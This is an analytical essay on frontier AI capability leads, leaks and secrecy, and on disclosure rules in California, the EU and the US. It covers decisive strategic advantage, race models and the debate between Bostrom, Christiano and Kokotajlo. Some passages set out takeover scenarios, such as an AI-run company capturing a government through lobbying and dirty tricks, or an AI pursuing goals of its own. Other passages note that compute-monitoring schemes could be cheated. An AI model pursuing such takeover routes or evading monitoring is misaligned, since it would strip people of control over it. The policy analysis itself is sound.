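Some people in the industry expected a lasting capability lead by now. TechCrunch reported in 2023 that Anthropic, in a pitch to investors, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects similar statements, including Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI improved fast enough.

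*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that a temporary speed advantage becomes a permanent lead. It points out that the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in about a year. The MMLU figure is weak evidence, because the top models were too close to the maximum score to improve much. But followers were still only months behind in late 2026, so Anthropic's prediction has not come true yet.

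Even with perfect secrecy, the leader would have to turn its discoveries into an advantage that lasts after rivals make the same discoveries themselves. In an appendix to the Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Davidson describes how a company might do this. The company automates AI research first and gets a burst of better methods. It then uses them to attract investors, or to earn more from each chip than anyone else can, and buys up most of the world's AI compute. By the time rivals discover the methods, they have too few chips to use them. Davidson adds that the company might lobby for rules that favour it or sabotage its rivals with cyberattacks.

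Chip makers and governments could block this plan. Nvidia would not want to depend on a single customer, and competition authorities would probably object. The developer would also have to finish buying while its methods were still secret, which might give it only a few months.

### Bostrom's argument about the gap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) summarises his argument that the outcome depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to go from human ability to far beyond it. In past technology races, the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. If the takeoff lasted a few weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had started, but if it lasted decades, many projects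 would go through it at the same time.

A takeoff of a year or two may or may not give the leader lasting dominance, because progress may speed up along the way. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only three. By Gan's equations, a follower six months behind on the same path would have made just 29% of the gain when the leader finished. The leader would still be six months ahead, but its lead in capability would be very large. Both the 18 months and the capability scale are assumptions taken from a scenario, so the example shows only that Bostrom's argument could hold with a time gap of today's size.

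Bostrom also considered how fast ideas spread, whether a government would seize the winner's gains, and whether the winner would use its advantage. He thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a group of people to form a "singleton", a single decision-maker for the whole world. People have to worry about disloyal colleagues, and most wouldn't gamble everything on an even chance of ruling the world.

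The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world. Readers of KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. One thought a surprise attack on Soviet cities would have been enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered. If the second reader was right, even a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons was not a decisive advantage.

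### Christiano's reply and Kokotajlo's answer

In a reply to Bostrom for the same discussion, Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread across the world because their owners earn more by selling them widely. He added that a small group that keeps its technology to itself will do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage makes up for its size. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this was conceivable but unlikely.

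The leading AI companies now have far larger budgets than that. By the same reasoning, a company that spends $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain. Christiano's objection is weaker than it was in 2014, though a 100-fold gain is still large.

One reader objected that a takeover doesn't require most of the world's output, and that controlling a few armies or being able to steal faster than the economy grows might be enough. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that others would probably confiscate a dominant company's assets before it could steal theirs. The route to takeover he took most seriously was a sudden change in what resources are worth. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company's share of all resources could jump from 0.01% to 90%. He thought this unlikely too, because it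 would have to take almost everyone by surprise.

In a later essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that if progress is gradual, other developers will already have AI nearly as good as the leader's. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* interprets this to mean that they could fight back fairly effectively and would soon reach the leader's present level, though the leader would have advanced further by then. As Kokotajlo describes the view, weaker projects would also form coalitions against the leader. Issawiki raises the good objection that progress could be gradual up to roughly human ability and then very fast, so the first system past that point might be much better than the runners-up.

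Christiano accepted part of the argument. In a passage that *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. But he doubted that anything as small as a company could do it.

Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, usually one already taken over by AIs, capturing the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks rather than war. He also defended the comparison with Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. When others pointed out that the Spanish had many local allies and brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. Its takeover might look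 like a war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice.

By this point Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree more about politics than about technology. If a company can take control of a government from within, a modest capability lead might be enough for lasting dominance, because the company wouldn't need to be stronger than a country. Governments have already acted against AI companies, for example when official action temporarily stopped access to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 in 2026. But we can't infer from this how well they would resist a company whose AI they had come to depend on.

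### How long would the lead have to last?

Davidson's appendix gives a rough estimate of how one company could outgrow the rest of the world economically. The company starts with a monopoly on frontier AI, which gives it nearly all of the world's useful machine thinking, but it also needs factories, robots and power plants. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of these. If the company acquired $1 trillion worth, kept its monopoly for nine months and doubled its capital every month, it would end up with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined.

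Capital has never grown anywhere near that fast. Davidson estimates that it would double about once a year just after AI matches people at everything. At that rate the company would have to keep its monopoly for 8.6 years, and longer if the rest of the world kept building too. He later added that AI might be far beyond human ability by the time a company tried this, which would make faster doubling more plausible. Even so, a purely economic takeover seems to require either a lead of many years or factories that can copy themselves in weeks.

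A country could do it more easily. Davidson thinks the United States might produce more than half of the world's output if it led in AI, and could then outgrow the rest of the world if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The incentive to trade would make the technology harder to contain. American companies would earn the most by having their AI direct the workers and machines in other countries' factories, such as Germany's, and the Germans would end up with the new robots and the knowledge of how to make them. A single company would find it easier to refuse such deals than a country full of competing firms would.

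War might be faster, but the attacker would risk nuclear retaliation. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that advanced AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined other countries' ability to threaten such retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that military strength may depend mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build. It also points out that a rival state could keep catching up by stealing the leader's models.

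Nobody has calculated how many months of lead would be decisive in a conflict. Gan tries several values to see whether two equally advanced countries could agree to pause AI development when either might secretly cheat. If a cheater gains a decisive advantage after the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress, the agreement never works, because inspections that both sides would accept could not catch the cheater in time. If it takes 12 months, the agreement works for about the first year of the pause. These results depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, but they show that the shorter a decisive lead is, the harder it is for rivals to trust one another.

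### What leaks do to a race

Leaks also change how developers behave before anyone has won. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

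Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The two balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. If every team knows all the capabilities, the best team wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second-best:

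s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. The leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
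| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In this race, more teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, while the race is safer when skill matters more than risk-taking. Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing. Even a leak that reveals only how far ahead the leader is, and none of its methods, could therefore be dangerous.

Leaked methods have two opposite effects in this model. They shrink the leader's lead, Δ, which makes it less careful. But if the losers will soon share in the winner's technology, losing matters less, so e falls, which makes the leader more careful. If leaks halve both Δ and e, the leader's safety doesn't change. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes the second effect in a model of rival countries, through a "winner's advantage" that runs from 0 to 1 (winner takes all) and depends partly on how far the benefits spill over to others.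 Which effect is stronger in reality probably depends on when the leak happens, because a method that leaks before the finish reduces the lead, while technology that spreads afterwards reduces the benefit of winning.

Bostrom focused on the first effect in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He assumed that some safety methods would slow development or reduce performance, so only a developer with a comfortable lead could use them and stay ahead. Openness about source code and research would narrow the gap between competitors, and might make it impossible to use those methods and still win. He still thought openness was mostly good in the short term, because more people could use existing technology at no extra cost, and he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals in the long term too.

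Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gets the opposite result for complete openness. In the model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When they race, they get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with about a 4% chance of catastrophe. If every company published all its findings immediately, each would voluntarily slow to that pace, because no company could get ahead, so there would be no prize to race for, and each would bear all the risk that its own research added.

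Bostrom and Gan could both be right, because they consider different amounts of leakage. Complete, instant openness removes the reward for being ahead, but if leaks take a few months, the leader still benefits briefly while competitors stay close. Today's AI companies are in this second situation, with delayed leaks. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals. The 75% is also an assumption, and Gan set the companies' eagerness to win so that they would race at the assumed speed.

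People who are losing may take even more risks than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 341 participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. Many chose the unsafe kind even when its private risk could reach 90%, and falling behind made them more likely to do so. A leader that stopped all leaks might therefore become more careful while its followers became more reckless. However, participants in a game have much less to lose than a company does.

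### Who pays for research, and who gets the dangerous parts

Leaks also reduce the reward for doing research. Suppose a company can spend $2 billion to find a method that will earn it an extra $500 million a month until rivals copy it. If the method stays secret for six months, the company makes $3 billion and the research is worth doing. If it leaks after three, the company earns only $1.5 billion and would do better to wait for somebody else to find it. Society loses if every company waits, because nobody finds the method, but once the method exists, society gains more when every developer can use it.

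AI companies keep spending more on research even though their leads are short, so leaks have not destroyed the incentive to do research so far. One reason may be that a company has to do its own research to be able to use other people's. Another is that investors may be paying for the chance of a much bigger prize later. If investors came to believe that no lead could last, they would probably invest less, and the race would slow down.

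Dangerous abilities, such as hacking, spread along with useful ones. A company whose model gets much better at hacking can use the months before followers catch up to warn software makers about weaknesses and let them fix them. If followers caught up within a month, many software makers would not be ready. A lead can therefore help defend against misuse even if it is short.

### Time for safety or power over everyone

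Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give American developers a margin to get safety right. In Gan's model of two countries, a leader six months ahead can stop improving its models for 12 months before the follower catches up. The follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader, but has less left to copy as it gets closer. If the leader keeps doing safety research during that pause, the modeled chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. Halving the leaks would allow a pause of about 15 months and reduce the chance to 18%.

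The pause is much shorter against a closer rival. A follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it catches up in 4.4 months. Another leading US company probably resembles this follower more than a Chinese developer with few chips does. A company could therefore have time to slow down before Moonshot catches up, but almost none before its rivals in San Francisco do.

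Most of the safety gain in Gan's model depends on a further assumption, that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for instance by stopping the other. If both sides pause for 24 months, the chance of catastrophe in the model is 7% under this assumption, but 79% if the follower carries on regardless. So a lead protects the world mainly if the winner can stop everyone else, which is close to the definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

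This power also worries critics of a single leader. Davidson describes how a small group could stage a coup with obedient AIs that run the government and much of the economy, and then block any trade that might help others catch up. Rivals with nearly equal AI would make this harder, and leaks help keep them nearly equal. The developer might not be in charge either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that using advanced AI to dominate the world may be a fundamentally flawed strategy, because the AI will probably have goals of its own.

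Developers could get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by sharing safety methods and keeping the rest secret, much as Bostrom proposed. In Gan's model, two countries that pause for 36 months reduce the remaining risk by about a third if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety, since some safety methods, such as training from human feedback, also improve products.

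## From whom are the gains hidden?

A developer that shares only some of its work has to decide what to keep secret and from whom. It can hide the existence of a research gain, its size or the method behind it, and it can hide any of these from rivals, governments or the public.

### Secrets with different audiences

If Anthropic is right that Alibaba distilled Claude in mid-2026, Alibaba's models probably gained some of Claude's abilities, though not Anthropic's methods. The public could see what both companies' models did, but until Anthropic described the campaign in September, they had no way to know how much of the improvement in Alibaba's models might have come from Claude.

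In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #60* reported. Outsiders learned that the gain existed and roughly how large it was, but they could not use the model or repeat its training. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same result for its own model, so OpenAI was not the only company that could reach that level, even though its method was secret.

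A company can also tell a government more than it tells anyone else. When their models found cryptographic weaknesses, Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government, while the public learned only that the weaknesses existed.

METR's October assessment of Anthropic shows how the audiences get in each other's way. Anthropic redacted evidence to keep it from rivals, but ordinary readers lost it too, because a company can't publish something for them alone. METR could still reveal whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The public therefore knows roughly how much Anthropic's research has sped up but can't check the estimate. (Readers might not have been able to settle the matter anyway, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.)

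### Models that stay inside

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) is the best-known account of unreleased models. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Delaney and Acharya describe a "hidden frontier" of systems well ahead of anything the public can use, and say that every major model spends months inside its company before release. Developers use some of that time for safety tests. But Delaney and Acharya expected companies to hold models back more as they got better at research, since selling them would give competitors the same help. Google already had a coding assistant for its own engineers, trained on the company's private data.

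They also doubted that the hidden frontier was safe from spies. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. The first is enough to deter hobby hackers, and the fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with the second level. A model protected at that level could be secret from the public and regulators but within reach of a determined foreign government.

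The latest evidence comes from the companies themselves. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a chart of the company's pretraining error, or loss, that included an unreleased model from that month. Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's charts, which show three internal models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心. None of the three was public at the time. The November model scored markedly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

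Outsiders have also seen some of what Anthropic's internal models can do. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on 2 December the company posted a proof by one of these models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians can check every step of the proof, but they can't learn from it how Anthropic trained the model. The model may be the November one in Kaplan's charts, though the dates alone can't establish that.

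Some models are available only to selected organisations. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study of 375 releases by four companies, lists Claude Mythos, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as models restricted in this way in early 2026. The public could read about these models but had to rely on the developers and their chosen customers for evidence of what the models could do.

Governments can restrict access as well. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. People already knew the models existed, so the controls limited who could use them without hiding anything new.

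### How long do companies use a model before releasing it?

The usual answer is a few months, but only a handful of cases have dates.

| Model | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training | Public release | 218 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First use by Anthropic's staff | Release of Claude Fable 5, a comparable public model | 105 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | First use by OpenAI's staff (Willison's guess) | Public release | About six weeks |
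| Anthropic's August 2026 model | August | Still unreleased on 4 December | More than three months |

These figures measure slightly different things. A company may finish training a model weeks before most of its staff can use it, so the count for GPT-4 would probably be shorter if it began with internal use. The cases also come from only two companies, and one of the dates is a guess from a spending chart.

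The sample could overstate or understate the typical delay. GPT-4 and Mythos Preview attracted attention partly because their developers held them back for so long, while a model released after two weeks gets little coverage. But a model that a company never releases has no delay to measure. If a company releases three models after two months each and never releases a fourth, its average delay is two months, and that average excludes the model outsiders know least about. Anthropic's Model 2 may turn out to be such a case.

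A long delay before a model's release doesn't prove that the company has a large lead in research. OpenAI's mathematics model stayed private for months, but its gold-medal score in a school contest doesn't show that it could design training methods or run experiments. It may also have been too slow or expensive for everyday work. To tell whether an unreleased model is helping the company make further private gains, outsiders would need to know how much the company's researchers use it.

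### Signs of private progress

Published results are the most direct sign of what an internal model can do. A correct proof of an open problem is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much compute the company used. A lack of published results is even less informative, because a company can keep its results to itself.

Release dates can hide a change in a company's rate of progress for months. Suppose a company improves its models by two index points a month and releases one every three months, so each is six points better than the last. If its pace doubles just after a release, outsiders see nothing for three months and then a jump of 12 points, which they could easily mistake for a single lucky breakthrough.

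Satellites can photograph a data centre, but a building full of chips that serve customers looks much like one full of chips that run AI researchers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips and publish the totals. In one of their examples, research on making models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute. In the other, where the company has agreed to slow down, that research takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. They concede that a company under pressure could cheat on the basic version of the scheme, but estimate that stronger audits would limit the error to about 6%.

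Watching for large training runs has become less useful too. A run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips only about a month, if each did 400 trillion useful operations a second. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer operations than that. backslashN points out that this is a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough to train such models.

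Hiring is even harder to interpret. A company that had automated much of its research might stop recruiting junior researchers, but so might one short of money. A company that wanted to avoid attention could move its researchers to other projects and keep its headcount the same.

Employees know far more than any of these signs reveal, but an employee's public warning might not persuade anybody. AI companies and their critics have made so many dramatic claims that a post about an internal model speeding up research would sound like advertising. Logs or internal papers would be more convincing, but rivals would want to read them too, so a whistleblower who published them would leak the company's methods along with the warning. Staff warnings may also reach the public too late. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, The New York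 Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the hack of Hugging Face that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Companies can also publish their own measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Aswad (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether this arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. The redactions from METR's report are a good reason to ask, since a company that controls what evaluators may publish can still keep the public from checking their work.

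### What California requires

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires some reports about models that a company uses only internally. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties apply to developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

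The public can't read these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests and requires the office to restrict them to staff who need them. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. The developer may remove trade secrets from the report if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

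The summaries also cover catastrophic risks rather than research progress. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company whose internal model had doubled the pace of its research would have to report that only if it affected such a risk. Developers must also report stolen model weights as a critical safety incident if the theft results in death or injury. That clause would not apply if a rival stole the weights of a leader's best internal model and used them quietly for research.

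Better methods also mean that a capable model can fall outside the law's definition of a frontier model. According to backslashN, Anthropic's compute figure includes reinforcement learning, so most of its 2026 models seem to fall outside the definition. Anthropic probably still counts as a frontier developer because of its largest models, but the duty to summarise internal risks covers only frontier models, so it could exclude a highly capable research model trained with less compute. A state agency must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions.

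### What Europe requires

The EU asks for much more about methods, but usually later. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a lower threshold than California's. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the Act, requires companies to send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" by the time a model goes on the market. The report must outline the model's design, training method and data, and describe how the company has used the model to develop other models. It should also summarise any new design that makes computing much more efficient, if this changes the risks. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security laws require them.

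A company that followed the code would therefore give a regulator an outline of some of its algorithmic secrets, but it wouldn't have to report on a model that never goes on the market. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, including with lighter tests before release, but the full assessment is due only before a model goes on the market or when its risks change materially. An internal model could still appear in the report on another product, because developers have to describe how they plan to improve that product over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models. How much the AI Office would learn from this depends on how much detail it accepts as a "high-level description".

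### What the White House has agreed

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 applies earlier, since its controls cover training as well as deployment. But it doesn't require the companies to tell the government anything. The signed document calls on developers to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls and hire an independent outside evaluator, according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Everyone doing this work reports to a committee of the company's own board.

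The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Duball found no announced means of enforcing it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves." The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so rivals may learn things at these meetings that the public doesn't.

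The US government sees some models before release through a separate voluntary review, in which companies can hand over a model for up to 30 days before launch. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to finished as possible. If staff had been using a model for 105 days by its launch, a 30-day review would begin after they had used it for 75 days. The review also seems to leave out open-weight models, which can spread a leaked ability furthest.

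The government hasn't published the rules of this review, so the public can't see the models or how the government oversees them. In September a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to release the rules, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). An ethics watchdog has since sued for information about what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime," according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

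### Do leaks make disclosure less necessary?

Leaks do weaken one argument for disclosure. If rivals can match a leader within months, the leader is less likely to gain lasting power over everyone else, so governments have less reason to watch for a single company pulling away. Leaks can also eventually inform the public, because anyone can test a follower's model with similar abilities if its weights are released.

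But the public would still wait a long time. Suppose a company uses a model internally for 105 days before releasing it, and an open-weight developer matches it 93 days after the release, which was Moonshot's lag in December. Independent researchers could then study a comparable open model about six and a half months after the company's staff began using theirs, and by then the staff would probably have moved on to a better one.

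Rivals are also poor substitutes for overseers. A competitor that learns of a dangerous ability has no duty to warn anyone and no authority to inspect the leader or make it stop. If it got the ability through distillation, it has a reason to keep quiet about the source. It may well respond by working faster, which is the opposite of what a regulator would want. Leaks can even strengthen the case for telling governments, because each leak spreads a dangerous ability, perhaps without the original safeguards.

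The companies' main objection, that disclosure helps competitors, is strongest for methods. A developer can often disclose the size of a gain without explaining how it was achieved. Pachocki proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A loss figure reveals little about the training method, though Kaplan warns that it also doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Disclosing even the size of a gain can help competitors, as the launch of o1-preview did, or make developers less careful, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race.

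Confidential reporting avoids most of these problems. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes that developers report to the federal government every three months on how far they have automated AI research and how well people oversee it. They would report important changes within four business days. The reports would inform the government about the pace of private progress, which California's law largely leaves out. IFP, a think tank, wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI also accepts that governments need to see how the most advanced abilities are developing.

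Confidential reports can also leak. Delaney and Acharya mention a US government employee who accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. A report that left out training methods would be less useful to a thief, and officials could judge the pace of research without knowing those methods. The public would still have to trust the officials, who may have their own reasons for wanting the best models built quickly.

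If competitors usually learn or rediscover a method within six months, a company also loses little by publishing it after a year. California already requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it doesn't require them to release the redacted parts once the secrets are out of date.
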